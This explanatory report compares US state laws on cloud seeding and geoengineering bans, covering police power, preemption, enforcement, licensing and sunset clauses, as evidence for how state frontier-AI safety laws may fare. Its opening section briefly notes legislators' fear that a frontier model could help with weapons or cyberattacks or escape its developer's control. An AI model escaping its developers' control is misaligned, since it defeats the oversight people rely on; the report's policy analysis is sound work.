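# What State Laws on Weather Modification, Cloning, Drones and Facial Recognition Suggest for Frontier AI Regulation

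## What can a state regulate, and why compare these four technologies?

US state legislatures write much of the everyday law of health and safety. Several times since the 1940s, they have used that authority on technologies that were new, feared or barely in use. They passed laws on weather modification (deliberately changing local weather, in practice mostly by seeding clouds to bring rain or snow or to reduce hail), human cloning, drones and facial recognition. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most capable AI models, and the older laws offer some evidence of how such early legislation turns out.

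A frontier model is an AI model at the leading edge of capability. State law identifies such models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, and one state bill set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations (The Next Web, 2026). Legislators fear that a frontier model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or mount a cyberattack, or could escape its developer's control. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) gives California's threshold for catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The fear became more concrete in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

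In this comparison, a technology is speculative as long as its main feared or hoped-for use is rare, unproven or does not yet exist. For AI, only the feared use is speculative. People work with frontier models every day, but legislators had to imagine a mass-casualty attack that used one.

### The police power

Lawyers call a state's general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people the "police power". LSU Law Center's *The Police Power* gives restaurant inspections, the control of communicable disease and clean drinking water as examples. Center for the Study of Federalism's *Police Power* (2006) describes the authority as inherent, so a state does not need a clause in the federal Constitution to license cloud seeders. Congress, however, must base each statute on one of its listed powers, most often the power over interstate commerce. The Tenth Amendment reserves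 to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states.

That division once kept Congress from regulating many things. In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on interstate trade in goods made with child labor because it thought the ban invaded the states' police power. The Court overruled that decision in 1941. By then, according to Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022), part of the official commentary on the Constitution, it had begun to uphold federal economic regulation generally. Congress can now regulate almost any technology that companies sell across state lines, so the practical question is usually whether it has done so. But under a 1992 Supreme Court ruling, Congress still may not order a state to enact or enforce a federal program. For example, it could override a state's drone law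 but could not make state officers enforce a federal one.

A court can strike down a state law that violates the Bill of Rights, for instance by restricting speech. It can also strike down a law that burdens trade between the states too heavily, even if Congress has passed nothing on the subject.

### Three forms of preemption

When a valid state law conflicts with a valid federal law, the federal law prevails, because the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". This displacement of state law is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides it into an express form and two implied ones, field and conflict preemption. To illustrate the differences, suppose that small delivery robots start using Ohio's sidewalks and the state passes a law about them.

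Preemption is express when Congress states it in a statute. If a federal Delivery Robot Act barred states from setting braking standards, Ohio's braking standard would be invalid, however sensible it was.

In field preemption, Congress writes no such sentence but sets up a federal office that licenses every robot, approves each route, certifies the operators and inspects the machines. A court may infer from such a complete scheme that Congress left the states no room. Ohio's own robot license is then invalid even if it only repeats the federal conditions. A court can infer the same when the federal interest in a subject is dominant enough, as with the registration of foreign nationals.

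Conflict preemption covers two situations. The first, which lawyers call impossibility, arises when nobody can obey both laws, as when federal rules require every robot to carry a flashing white light and Ohio bans flashing white lights on sidewalks. The Supreme Court has found impossibility even where a company could have asked the federal government for permission to follow the state rule, or could have stopped selling the product. The second arises when a state law is an obstacle to a federal purpose. If Congress deliberately let manufacturers choose among three kinds of brake to find out which works best, and Ohio required one of them, a manufacturer could comply with both laws, but Ohio's rule would undermine the experiment and a court could strike it down.

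Congress can also protect state law with a savings clause, a provision that limits how much a federal statute preempts (Duke University, 2022). The protection depends on the clause's wording, and courts can still find state law preempted. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules preempted certain state-law injury claims, even though the federal statute contained a clause preserving such claims.

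Whether federal law displaces a state law depends on what Congress intended, and judges have sometimes presumed that it does not displace the states' historic police powers unless Congress clearly meant it to. That presumption has weakened. Constitution Annotated (2022) reports that the Supreme Court stopped applying it to express preemption in 2016, and that the Court makes exceptions for subjects the states have not traditionally regulated and for subjects with a long federal presence. The first exception poses a difficulty for any law on a new technology. A law on delivery robots, for example, covers something no state has traditionally regulated, but it could also be described as a law on sidewalk hazards, which every state has traditionally regulated. Much of the argument in such a case is over which description the judge accepts.

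Two disputes show how much can depend on wording and on motive. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto, the maker of the weed killer Roundup, against a Missouri man who said the company had failed to warn him about the product's dangers. Federal pesticide law bars state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. NPR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) reported that the majority held his claim would impose such a requirement. The phrase therefore blocked an injured person's lawsuit, as well as labeling rules passed by state legislatures.

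The older dispute concerned nuclear power, where federal law occupies the field of safety. California had banned new nuclear plants until a state agency found that spent fuel could be adequately stored and that a means of disposal existed. Two utilities sued and lost in 1983. The Court accepted that California was worried about the plants' economics and the state's electricity supply, which lay outside the federal field. A similar law based on fear of radiation would probably have been struck down. Judges still disagree about how far to look into a legislature's motives. In a 2019 case about uranium mining in Virginia, Justice Gorsuch's lead opinion warned against such inquiries, while Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, thought the purpose of the state's law put it inside the federal field.

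### Who enforces a statute, and how

Even a valid state law needs someone to enforce it, and the legislature decides who. If the penalty is criminal, a prosecutor has to bring the charge and prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and the offender faces a fine or prison. If the penalty is civil, the state's attorney general usually sues for money and a court order to stop the violation. Minnesota's data privacy act is typical of civil enforcement. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act (“MCDPA”)* lists court orders, the state's litigation costs and penalties of up to $7,500 per violation, and states that only the attorney general may enforce the act.

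When a state requires a license or permit, nobody may begin until an agency agrees, so the agency learns who is active without having to catch anyone, and it can revoke the permission later. A reporting duty also makes the regulated company supply information. The company must publish or file something, and it breaks the law if it stays silent or lies. The frontier-AI statutes rely heavily on reporting duties.

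The remaining tool is the private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the statute without waiting for a state official. Businesses and consumer advocates fight over it harder than any other tool. *Enforcement of Privacy Laws*, by the advocacy group EPIC, argues that the small sums privacy statutes award to individuals add up to a serious threat when a company has mistreated many people, whereas a company that fears only a busy attorney general may gamble on never being caught. It adds that states where only the attorney general can enforce the law have seen little enforcement and little compliance. Bloomberg Law's *Paper Tiger State Privacy Laws Worse Than Having No Law at All* makes a related complaint about seven states, including Florida, Oregon and Utah, that left enforcement to regulators without giving them more resources. Both pieces argue for private suits, so their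 criticism of leaving enforcement to officials deserves some skepticism. The claim about resources is easier to check because budgets are public.

Legislatures can combine these tools, and their choice affects what records a historian can later find. Permit systems produce applications and private suits produce court dockets, but a criminal ban that has never been used may leave no record beyond the statute itself.

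### Sunset clauses and moratoria

Lawmakers who are unsure about a technology can also add a sunset clause, which makes a whole act or a single paragraph expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the text kept by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, for example, one paragraph of the state's privacy act had an expiry date of January 31, 2026. Until then, the attorney general had to send a company a warning letter before suing it. The attorney general can now go straight to court, so the sunset made the law stricter here. More often, legislatures use a sunset in case they have guessed wrong. They must vote again to keep the law, by which time people know more, but a useful law may lapse because the legislature is busy with something else.

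A moratorium suspends an activity, either for a fixed period or until some condition is met. California's nuclear law was close to the second kind, since building could resume once the state agency was satisfied about the waste. In the current argument over AI, a moratorium would instead suspend state legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft bill that would displace state laws on AI development for three years. Legally, both proposals are express preemption with a time limit.

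### Four questions for four cases

The four older technologies all drew early legislation but otherwise have little in common. States began to regulate cloud seeding when cloud seeders were already selling their services, but regulated human cloning before anyone had produced a cloned child. The federal government has long controlled the airspace drones fly in, whereas Congress has never banned human cloning. Illinois let individuals sue over the misuse of their face data, while Texas and Washington left enforcement to their attorneys general. These differences make the comparison useful, because if a pattern holds despite them, no single difference is likely to explain it.

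The same four questions apply to each case:

1. Why did the legislature act? The trigger might be an injury, a lobby, a news story or a moral objection, and the nuclear case shows that the stated reason can decide whether the law survives.
2. Did the law bind anyone, and did anyone get caught?
3. What did federal law do? It may have displaced the statute, left it alone, or never addressed the subject.
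4. What did the statute change without enforcement? Companies may have altered their plans, or other states may have copied the text. It may also have been a symbolic law, one whose main effect is to express a position.

The four cases are a small sample and were not chosen at random. States legislated on all four technologies, so the comparison can show what happened after legislatures acted but offers little evidence about why they leave other new technologies alone. The states' laws are also not independent of one another, because legislators borrow bills from other states.

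The second question raises the hardest problem, which is that a lack of prosecutions doesn't show whether a ban worked. Suppose Ohio bans delivery robots and prosecutes nobody for ten years. The ban may have deterred companies, there may have been no robots to ban, or companies may be using robots while the authorities do nothing. We need other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

| Reading of zero prosecutions | States without the law | The state with the law | The enforcing office |
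|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The activity goes on | It drops or moves away after passage | Has staff and answers complaints |
| Nothing to prosecute | No activity there either | None before passage, none after | Gets no credible complaints |
| Neglect | The activity goes on | It carries on in the open | Has no budget, or ignores complaints |

Evidence that a law deters an activity comes mainly from comparison with states that have no such law. That comparison fails when every state has passed the same ban or when the activity is easy to hide. Company records can sometimes help in those cases. A record showing that a firm canceled an Ohio launch and gave the statute as its reason is good evidence of deterrence, and better than a legislator's assurance that the law is working.

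The count of zero may be wrong. IAPP's *Emerging trends*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that few investigations under state privacy laws have become public, and that attorneys general have often pursued privacy cases under older laws on unfair competition or false advertising. A count of cases under only the newer statutes would miss those. A company that changes its practices after a warning letter may never appear in a court record.

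The reason a law goes unused can also change over time. A ban on a technology that does not exist deters nobody. If the technology arrives fifteen years later, the law may still go unused, either because it now deters people or because the state neglects to enforce it. A finding about any of these laws therefore holds only for the years it covers.

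## How did states regulate cloud seeding from the 1940s to the 1980s?

Cloud seeding freezes cloud droplets that have stayed liquid below water's usual freezing point. A seeder releases fine particles, usually of silver iodide, from a plane or a ground burner, and the droplets freeze on contact. The ice then grows until it falls as snow or rain. To prevent hail, seeders add so many particles that, in theory, the available water forms many small hailstones, none large enough to ruin a crop.

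When researchers sponsored by General Electric wanted to test cloud seeding outdoors in the 1940s, the company's lawyers warned of legal trouble. The researchers moved the work under military contracts, partly because the federal government has some immunity from lawsuits. The law professor Ray Jay Davis recounts this in *Four Decades of American Weather Modification Law* and divides what followed into four periods. Courts made most of the law from 1946 to 1957, legislatures from 1957 to 1966, and executive agencies from 1966 to 1976, after which the states began to withdraw. Davis acknowledges that the periods overlap, and the most violent dispute of those decades, in the Appalachians, involved judges, legislators and a state board within about five years.

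### The early lawsuits

After a severe drought in 1949, New York City hired a meteorologist, Wallace Howell, to seed clouds over its Catskill reservoirs. The owners of a nearby resort, the Nevele Country Club, asked a trial court to stop him. They feared floods and argued that even the threat of rain would hurt their business. In the New York Supreme Court's *Slutsky v. City of New York* (1950), Justice Pecora refused a temporary injunction. He called the dangers "purely speculative", held that the owners had no property right in the clouds, and weighed a resort's possible inconvenience against the water supply of about ten million people. The city stopped seeding anyway, probably for political reasons, according to Davis.

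Suits followed in California, Texas, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Washington during the 1950s. No court in these cases ordered a seeder to pay damages, but according to Davis, every suit hurt the project it challenged. Opponents could also stop a project by threatening to sue or lobbying.

Davis's summary that seeders prevailed in court has one exception, which he had described in 1970. Farmers around Jeff Davis County, Texas, had hired seeders to suppress hail, and local ranchers complained that the seeding cost them rain. The trial judge agreed and granted a temporary injunction, which the higher courts upheld in a narrower form. The judge had relied heavily on the ranchers' testimony about what they had seen, and in *State Regulation of Weather Modification*, Davis thought the judge had got the facts wrong. Even in this case, nobody proved a loss that a court could measure in money.

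### Why plaintiffs could not prove causation

To win damages, a plaintiff must prove a loss, that the defendant caused it, and a legal basis for liability, such as negligence. Plaintiffs in seeding cases usually failed to prove causation. *Proof of Legal Causation in Weather Modification Litigation*, by Davis and St.-Amand, describes a 1974 Michigan trial in enough detail to show why. St.-Amand had testified for the seeder, so their judgment of the rival experts isn't neutral, but the basic measurements are useful whichever side one takes.

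Michael Reinbold farmed about 50 miles east of an area where a group of drought-stricken farmers had hired Irving Krick's company to make rain. On the afternoon of July 11, 1972, hail and heavy rain wrecked Reinbold's crops. He put his uninsured loss at $37,500 and sued. One of Krick's generators, 145 miles away in the town of Holland, had run from midnight to 11 a.m. that day and released a total of 5.5 grams of silver iodide.

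Reinbold had to prove that the particles had reached his farm in time and that the storm would have been less severe without them. On the first point, his expert calculated that the particles had begun to drift east at about eight in the morning. Krick replied that a temperature inversion, a layer of warm air that holds down the air beneath it, had trapped them until at least half past ten. The second point was harder to prove. The defense pointed out that dust and smoke supply the air with natural particles on which ice can form, and that these would have far outnumbered Krick's. Five days after Reinbold's storm, hail had caused heavy damage in the same part of Michigan on a day when nobody in the state was seeding. The defense also showed the jurors a vial of five grams of silver iodide, roughly the amount the Holland generator had released. The jury found for Krick.

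Nobody can observe the same cloud both seeded and unseeded, so the effects of seeding were hard to prove. This protected seeders in court but also made their advertising hard to believe, and Davis and St.-Amand warned them that plaintiffs could use their past boasts as evidence. Davis wrote in 1970 that better techniques and fuller records would make losses easier to prove and so expose seeders to more suits. Twenty years later, in *Black Clouds and Silver Iodide*, Davis still knew of no case in which a judge had imposed liability for harm.

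### Licenses and permits

Courts were a poor place to regulate seeding for another reason. Somebody usually had to wait until the planes were flying before suing, and a judge who had taught himself cloud physics for one case was unlikely ever to hear a second. Dry western states in particular wanted the extra water and some control over the people selling it. Their legislatures settled on a system with two separate approvals, one for the seeder and one for the project. In its fuller versions it worked roughly like this:

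1. The seeder applies for a professional license. A state agency checks the applicant's training or experience and, in some states, whether the applicant has enough money to carry out the work.
2. For each project, the seeder applies for a permit, which covers a particular area, period and method. The seeder also posts a bond or shows proof of liability insurance.
3. The seeder publishes a notice in newspapers in the target area, and some states hold a hearing.
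4. The agency grants or refuses the permit. Illinois, Kansas and North Dakota came to require that the plan list the weather conditions in which seeding must stop.
5. The seeder reports on the work, and the agency can suspend the permit if seeding threatens public safety.

Many statutes fell well short of this. In some states, applicants listed their qualifications and no official checked them. Wyoming was stricter and required seeders to be registered professional engineers, but Davis considered that qualification irrelevant to the job.

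Davis wrote in 1987 that two-thirds of the states had passed weather modification laws by the end of the second period, in 1966. That figure looks high, because his own 1970 article counted 29 states with legislation "of one sort or another", and a few of those statutes did little more than declare an interest in the subject. *Weather Resources Law at Sunset and High Noon* includes a list of laws in force in January 1982 that covers 32 states, which is close to two-thirds. On either count, fewer states closely supervised seeding than had a statute.

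A license also helped seeders in court. Under Texas law, properly licensed seeding could not be treated as an ultrahazardous activity, for which a defendant is liable for harm even without having been careless. In 1974 a group of Texas landowners argued, as ranchers had before them, that they were entitled to natural rain. The seeders answered that the legislature had since passed a law regulating seeding and that the state had given them a permit. They also called experts who denied that seeding had reduced the rain. Davis and St.-Amand report that the judge ruled for the seeders.

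Few people came to permit hearings, where they could have objected before seeding began. Complaints tended to arrive once seeding was under way or the season was over. But officials could refuse permits, and in the early 1970s a Colorado official refused one for hail suppression, relying on a local vote against it.

### The Appalachian drought dispute

In the East, the pressure to regulate came from people who wanted seeding stopped. Fruit growers in Pennsylvania, Maryland, West Virginia and Virginia formed the Blue Ridge Weather Modification Association in 1957, after a year of bad hail, and hired a seeding company. A long drought followed. Dairy and grain farmers saw dark clouds break up after planes flew toward them, and blamed the fruit growers. Time's *Battle of the Clouds* reported threats to shoot at the planes. In Mercersburg, Pennsylvania, someone cut down 138 of an orchardist's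 plum trees, and suspicion fell on the farmers. The orchardist then left the association.

Both sides may have been wrong about what seeding could do. Time cited a University of Arizona study that found no statistically detectable effect. A National Academy of Sciences panel was more hopeful in 1966, estimating that 14 seeding projects in the eastern United States had raised rainfall in their target areas by an average of 10 to 20 percent. Neither finding supported the farmers' belief that seeding had caused the drought.

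The growers had one of their ground generators in Ayr Township, in Fulton County, Pennsylvania, just outside the area they wanted to protect. The township banned weather modification by ordinance and prosecuted David Fulk for running a generator. A justice of the peace found against him, and he appealed. Meanwhile the Pennsylvania Natural Weather Association, a group of residents and others, sued to stop all the seeding. The judge who heard both cases together died before writing an opinion, so Judge MacPhail decided them from the transcript on February 28, 1968.

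In *Pennsylvania Natural Weather Ass'n v. Blue Ridge Weather Modification Ass'n* (1968), Judge MacPhail disagreed with the New York court and held that every landowner has a property right in the clouds and the water in them, though the right must yield to seeding done in the public interest under government control. He still refused the landowners an injunction because they had not clearly proved injury. The drought stretched from Maine to Virginia, and it had begun before the seeding in question and continued after it. No witness could connect a particular flight with a particular loss. MacPhail found that, on the evidence, nobody could prove or disprove that seeding changed how much rain fell in a given place.

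On the same day, he upheld Ayr Township's ordinance and ruled against Fulk. Together, the two decisions explain much of the appeal of a ban. The landowners had to prove that seeding had hurt them and could not, while the township only had to prove that Fulk had run the machine. A legislature can use the police power to ban an activity while scientists still disagree about whether it is harmful, and a prosecutor can enforce the ban without resolving that disagreement.

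In November 1965 Pennsylvania's legislature made cloud seeding a misdemeanor in any county whose commissioners declared it harmful. In January 1968 it repealed that act and set up a Weather Modification Board to license seeders instead. The new act declared that the state should encourage scientific experiments, but it prohibited lightning suppression and required licensees who caused a drought or a damaging storm to compensate farmers, apparently whether or not they had been careless. Davis considered the act hostile to the industry and regretted that West Virginia had copied it. In practice, the licensing act could look much like a ban. The board announced that it had posted signs at airports in the south of the state warning that cloud seeding was prohibited in Pennsylvania, and that it would send up planes to watch areas where it suspected seeding (Lancaster Farming, 1969).

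### Maryland's temporary bans

Maryland banned seeding outright. In the preamble, printed in the Maryland General Assembly's *Session Laws, 1965*, legislators described three especially dry growing seasons and a conflict between orchardists and farmers that "cannot be reconciled". They cited recent "incidents of violence" and said they wanted time for a dispassionate review. They found that many people thought seeding caused drought, but did not find that it did. The ban's immediate aim was to keep the peace. Hail suppression was already a paid service in the region, unlike the solar geoengineering that states have begun to ban since 2024.

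The ban took effect on March 30, 1965, as an emergency measure. The Maryland General Assembly (1965) set a maximum penalty of a $1,000 fine and three years in prison, and a sunset clause ended the act on September 1, 1967. Legislators let the ban lapse for ten months. The Maryland General Assembly's *Session Laws, 1968* contain a new ban with the same penalties, which ran from July 1968 to September 1969. The new act does not include a preamble or the findings of the studies. The next extension, in the Maryland General Assembly's *Laws of Maryland* (1969), ran until September 1971. By January 1982, Maryland was no longer listed among the states with weather modification laws.

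Maryland's ban was at most one of several reasons the fruit growers stopped seeding. They had paid for seeding in the summers of 1963 and 1964 but arranged none for 1965, the first season under the ban, which suggests that it deterred them. However, they also stopped in the parts of their target area outside Maryland, and by then they had a prosecution, a lawsuit and angry neighbors to consider. Davis's list of seeding litigation up to 1970 includes no prosecution under the ban, and its only criminal case is Fulk's, in Pennsylvania.

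After making cloud seeding a crime statewide, Maryland considered a narrower ban in 1983. The bill, in the Maryland General Assembly's *Session Laws, 1983*, would originally have banned seeding in four western counties for two years, with penalties of up to $50,000 and five years in prison and an exemption for anyone who followed the federal rules. Legislators appear to have replaced the ban before passage with a provision letting county commissioners license seeders and require reports. The Maryland General Assembly's *Session Laws, 1995* give that power to Frederick, Garrett and Washington counties, and it was still in the state code when Justia published *License for weather modification in Frederick, Garrett, and Washington counties* (2015).

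### What the federal government did

Clouds cross state lines, and Howell, New York's rainmaker, argued in 1950 that only federal regulation could work. The Harvard Crimson's *Rainmaker Howell Advises Federal Control* reported his view more than a decade before his company became a defendant in the Blue Ridge case. Congress never took his advice and funded research instead. GAO, the congressional audit office, put federal spending on weather modification at about $74 million for fiscal years 1959 to 1970.

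In 1958 Congress also made the National Science Foundation responsible for receiving reports on seeding, but in 1968 it repealed the foundation's power to demand them. For a few years reporting was voluntary, and most of the seeders who still reported were federal contractors. The Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1971 made reporting mandatory again. Anyone who tries to change the weather in the United States must report the activity to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and a knowing violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act gave no federal official the power to license seeders or refuse projects, so a company that met the federal reporting requirements could still need a state permit.

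An advisory board created under a 1976 act studied whether the federal government should do more and reported in 1978, but Davis noted nine years later that nobody had carried out its recommendations. States dealt with cross-border effects themselves. Colorado prohibited seeding from its territory to change the weather in any state that banned seeding for Colorado's benefit. Idaho complained that seeding in upwind Oregon and Washington might take its rain, and in the late 1970s both states promised not to reduce it.

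### The retreat

Enthusiasm for regulation peaked in the early to mid-1970s, when several states were also seeding clouds themselves. South Dakota began a statewide program in 1971 that other states regarded as a model. Donnan, Pellett and colleagues recount in *The Rise and Fall of the South Dakota Weather Modification Program* that the legislature withdrew the program's funding in 1976.

From 1976 on, about two-thirds of the states adopted general sunset laws, which put whole agencies up for review. Maryland's earlier sunset clause had applied only to a single ban. Under the general laws, a weather board with hardly any applicants had a weak case for continuing. Davis records that Wyoming abolished its board in 1981 because it had so little to do, and gave the work to the state engineer. South Dakota moved its commission's powers to another board the same year, and the governor cited the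 decline in seeding as the reason.

Illinois had passed one of the most carefully drafted statutes in the country, and its legislature scheduled the law to expire in October 1981. After a review, legislators renewed it for ten years but dropped the professional license requirement and replaced a board of interest group representatives with one made up of state agency heads. California went further and kept only the requirement to publish a notice before seeding.

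Davis attributes the retreat from regulation mainly to economics. Regulation cost money when state budgets were tight and deregulation was popular, and the small seeding industry had too few political allies to protect its programs or its regulators. Flooding in Utah also made it hard to ask the state's legislature to pay for more snow. Legislators may also have felt less urgency because decades of lawsuits had produced no award of damages. The retreat was only partial, and about 1990 Davis still counted 24 states that required permits. Colorado still issues them under its 1972 act, according to NAWMC's *State/Province Policy and Regulations*, and now also helps pay for the seeding.

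## What have the state geoengineering bans since 2024 achieved?

States had been loosening their cloud-seeding laws since the late 1970s, but Tennessee banned weather modification in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. The bans cover both cloud seeding and solar geoengineering, a proposed way to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

The best-known method of solar geoengineering would spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, global temperatures fell by roughly 0.5°C for about two years. Another method would spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to brighten them. Nobody is yet using such methods to manage the climate, according to *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026). Each ban therefore covers both a speculative technology and cloud seeding, which western states have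 used for decades.

### What the three statutes prohibit

The central prohibition is nearly the same in all three laws. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 709* (2024) prohibits the intentional release of chemicals, substances or "apparatus" into the atmosphere with the "express purpose" of affecting temperature, weather or the intensity of sunlight. The Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2025-157* (2025) and the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 46* (2025) add climate to that list. The laws differ much more in their penalties.

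| | Tennessee | Florida | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent required | Intentional release, with the express purpose of changing temperature, weather or sunlight | Express purpose of changing temperature, weather, climate or sunlight | Intentional release, with the same express purpose as in Florida |
| Exemptions | None | None | Firefighting, and aerial farm and forestry spraying, below 1,000 feet |
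| Penalty in the act itself | None | Felony, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000 ($5,000 for aircraft operators) | None |
| Who investigates | The act names nobody | Department of Environmental Protection | The act names nobody, but a state department collects and publishes reports |

Legislators in Tennessee and Louisiana attached their bans to general environmental laws, and any punishment for breaking the bans would have to come from those laws. Hester and Segall, however, describe Tennessee's law as a criminal ban.

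The most important words in these statutes are "express purpose." An airline burns fuel to move passengers, so its exhaust, including the white trails that worry many of the bans' supporters, is legal in all three states even if it affects the weather. Cloud seeders don't have this defense, because customers pay them to change the weather.

None of the three enacted laws sets a minimum quantity for a release. In Florida, a scientist who releases a few pounds of particles to check a computer model commits the same felony as a company trying to cool the planet. The enacted laws apply only to releases into the atmosphere, but Hester and Segall warn that loosely written bills could reach a researcher who only runs a climate model.

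Florida's ban may still apply to people it was not aimed at. Federal reporting rules exempt farmers who use heaters, fans or fogging devices to protect crops from frost, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2025). The state's ban has no such exemption, and a grower who fogs an orange grove on a cold night is arguably releasing a substance to affect the temperature. Legislators also repealed the old law, including a provision that let the state issue emergency licenses to disperse fog or help put out fires.

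The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026) amended the state's ban to specify that a banned release can happen through "the burning of fuel in an aircraft engine". The bill passed the Senate 29–2 and the House 74–22 and became law without the governor's signature, according to the bill history in the Louisiana Legislature's *SB189* (2026). Ordinary flights remain legal because the amendment keeps the "express purpose" test. If Louisiana tried to enforce the amendment against ordinary exhaust, it would probably lose, because federal law expressly bars states from enforcing their own emission standards for aircraft engines unless those standards match the federal ones. Staff of the Florida House of Representatives raised this point in 2025 when they analyzed their own state's bill.

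### Why legislators acted

Many supporters of the bans believe in "chemtrails", the idea that aircraft trails are chemicals that a government or a hidden organization is spraying on the public. Hester and Segall report that about a tenth of Americans hold this belief and that anti-vaccination organizations have coordinated campaigns for state bans. Flying's *Louisiana Advances Ban on 'Chemtrails'* reported that a Louisiana state representative claimed contrails were changing weather patterns. Contrails, or condensation trails, form when hot, humid engine exhaust meets very cold air. NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have rejected the chemtrail theory.

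Tennessee's sponsors instead described their bill as environmental protection, according to WDEF's *Tennessee bill seeks to ban chemical-based weather modification*, while several news outlets linked it to chemtrails. The act's preamble asserts that the federal government, or others working for it, "may conduct geoengineering experiments" and that some may take place in Tennessee. It also states, correctly, that the risks of large-scale geoengineering are poorly understood.

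The suspicion of federal experiments has less support. In 2023 the White House published a plan for research on reflecting sunlight, but it did not endorse using the technology. NOAA studies the stratosphere with balloons and aircraft, and has said that it neither conducts weather modification experiments nor plans to. The preamble cites no experiment in Tennessee. Even if there were one, a state generally cannot regulate federal operations unless Congress consents, so the ban would be weakest against the federal government, which worried legislators most.

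Distrust of private experiments has a firmer basis. The start-up Make Sunsets has released small amounts of reflective material without first seeking public support. In Alameda, California, University of Washington researchers planned to test cloud brightening but told neither residents nor local leaders well in advance, and the city council voted unanimously against the experiment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* gives both examples. The federation campaigns for more of this research, which makes its criticism of the experimenters more credible. It also notes that outdoor experiments are rare. One tracker lists 14 for the years 2008 to 2028, including canceled and future ones, and only three have been completed. The two cases show that some experimenters did not keep the public informed, but not that their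 releases hurt anyone.

Other people dislike the idea of dimming the sun. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called it "kooky", and a person can agree with him without believing anything about contrails. GAO notes that in several studies most Americans surveyed viewed solar geoengineering research negatively.

### How Florida enforces its ban

Florida is the only one of the three states that built an enforcement system, and legislators approved it by 28–9 in the Senate and 82–28 in the House. It works as follows:

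1. The act repealed the state's licensing system, which dated from 1957. It had resembled other states' systems, with a $1,000 application fee, and breaking its rules was a misdemeanor, with a maximum of 60 days in jail and a $500 fine.
2. Releasing a substance to change the weather became a felony. Each violation counts separately, and prosecutors can charge a company's officers, directors and employees.
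3. Anyone who sees a suspected violation can report it to the Department of Environmental Protection online or by phone, mail or email. The department must screen the reports, investigate those that deserve it, and pass some to the health or emergency management authorities.
4. Since October 2025, every public-use airport has had to tell the state's transportation department each month whether it has hosted any aircraft equipped for weather modification. The transportation department forwards the combined results to the environmental department and the police.
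5. An airport that fails to report loses state money for its projects until it complies.

The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, put pressure on the airports before the reporting duty began. *AG Uthmeier enforces new law that bans weather modification* (Sanchez, 2025) reports that he wrote to them in July 2025 to remind them of the funding penalty and ask for help to "catch those who seek to weaponize science". He also blamed cloud seeding for floods in Texas that month, a claim that meteorologists rebutted within hours.

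The Orlando television station News 6 used public records requests to obtain the first two months of airport reports, covering October and November 2025. Every airport in the state answered "No" to every question. Airport staff told the station they were unsure what to look for. The answers would be weak evidence on their own, because a person releasing particles from a balloon does not need an airport.

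The public was far more active, and by early March 2026 it had sent the environmental department more than 20,000 complaints, or about 80 a day. The department had found no evidence of weather modification or of the equipment for it. A spokesperson said many people had mistaken clouds or contrails for spraying (Ritchie, 2026, *Florida gets over 20,000 weather modification claims*). The department forwarded "numerous" complaints to the Department of Health. The Jacksonville radio station WOKV asked what had come of those complaints, how many people staffed the hotline and what it cost, but had received no answers when it published its story.

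No reliable figure for the cost exists. Before the vote, legislative staff predicted that the system would cost the state an unspecified amount and that airports would have expenses too. The nearest comparison is from Wyoming, where the legislature's analysts estimated that monitoring the airspace under a proposed ban would cost $500,000 a year.

By far the most plausible of the three explanations for Florida's lack of prosecutions is that there was nothing to prosecute. The department takes complaints and looks into them, so neglect is not the reason. The old licensing records also suggest there was nobody to deter. According to News 6, the department had never received an application under the 1957 law. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) reports only that there were none in the previous ten years. Hester and Segall write that the banned activity had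 never occurred in Florida, but a lack of license applications can't prove that. The Federation of American Scientists complains that the state nevertheless presents the ban as a success. To support that claim, Florida would need to show that a company had planned a release there and dropped it because of the law.

The ban may still deter a future start-up. So far, its most visible result has been a large number of mistaken reports, which did give a state agency a reason to explain publicly what contrails are.

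### The bills in other states

Many states have considered bans like Florida's, but few have enacted them. By Hester and Segall's count, legislators in 38 states introduced 133 bills between 2023 and July 2026 to prohibit solar geoengineering, weather modification or both, and only Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana enacted bans. In the 2026 sessions, the Federation of American Scientists counted 70 bills in 29 states, of which one became law. It was probably Louisiana's amendment on aircraft fuel, since the number of states with a ban stayed at three.

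Some of the bills would have interfered with the states' own work. Nine states had active cloud-seeding programs in July 2024: California, Colorado, Idaho, Nevada, New Mexico, North Dakota, Texas, Utah and Wyoming. Nine states were spending or planning to spend a total of at least $20 million on seeding that year. Legislators have proposed bans in five of the states with programs: Idaho, North Dakota, Texas, Utah and Wyoming. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1154* would have barred government bodies from modifying the weather, adding the ban to the same chapter of the agriculture code that authorizes local seeding.

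None of the three states that enacted bans is on the list of nine. Bans face organized opposition where farmers and water agencies rely on seeding, which probably helps explain why those bills failed. This opposition cannot be the whole explanation, because most states without seeding programs have not passed bans either.

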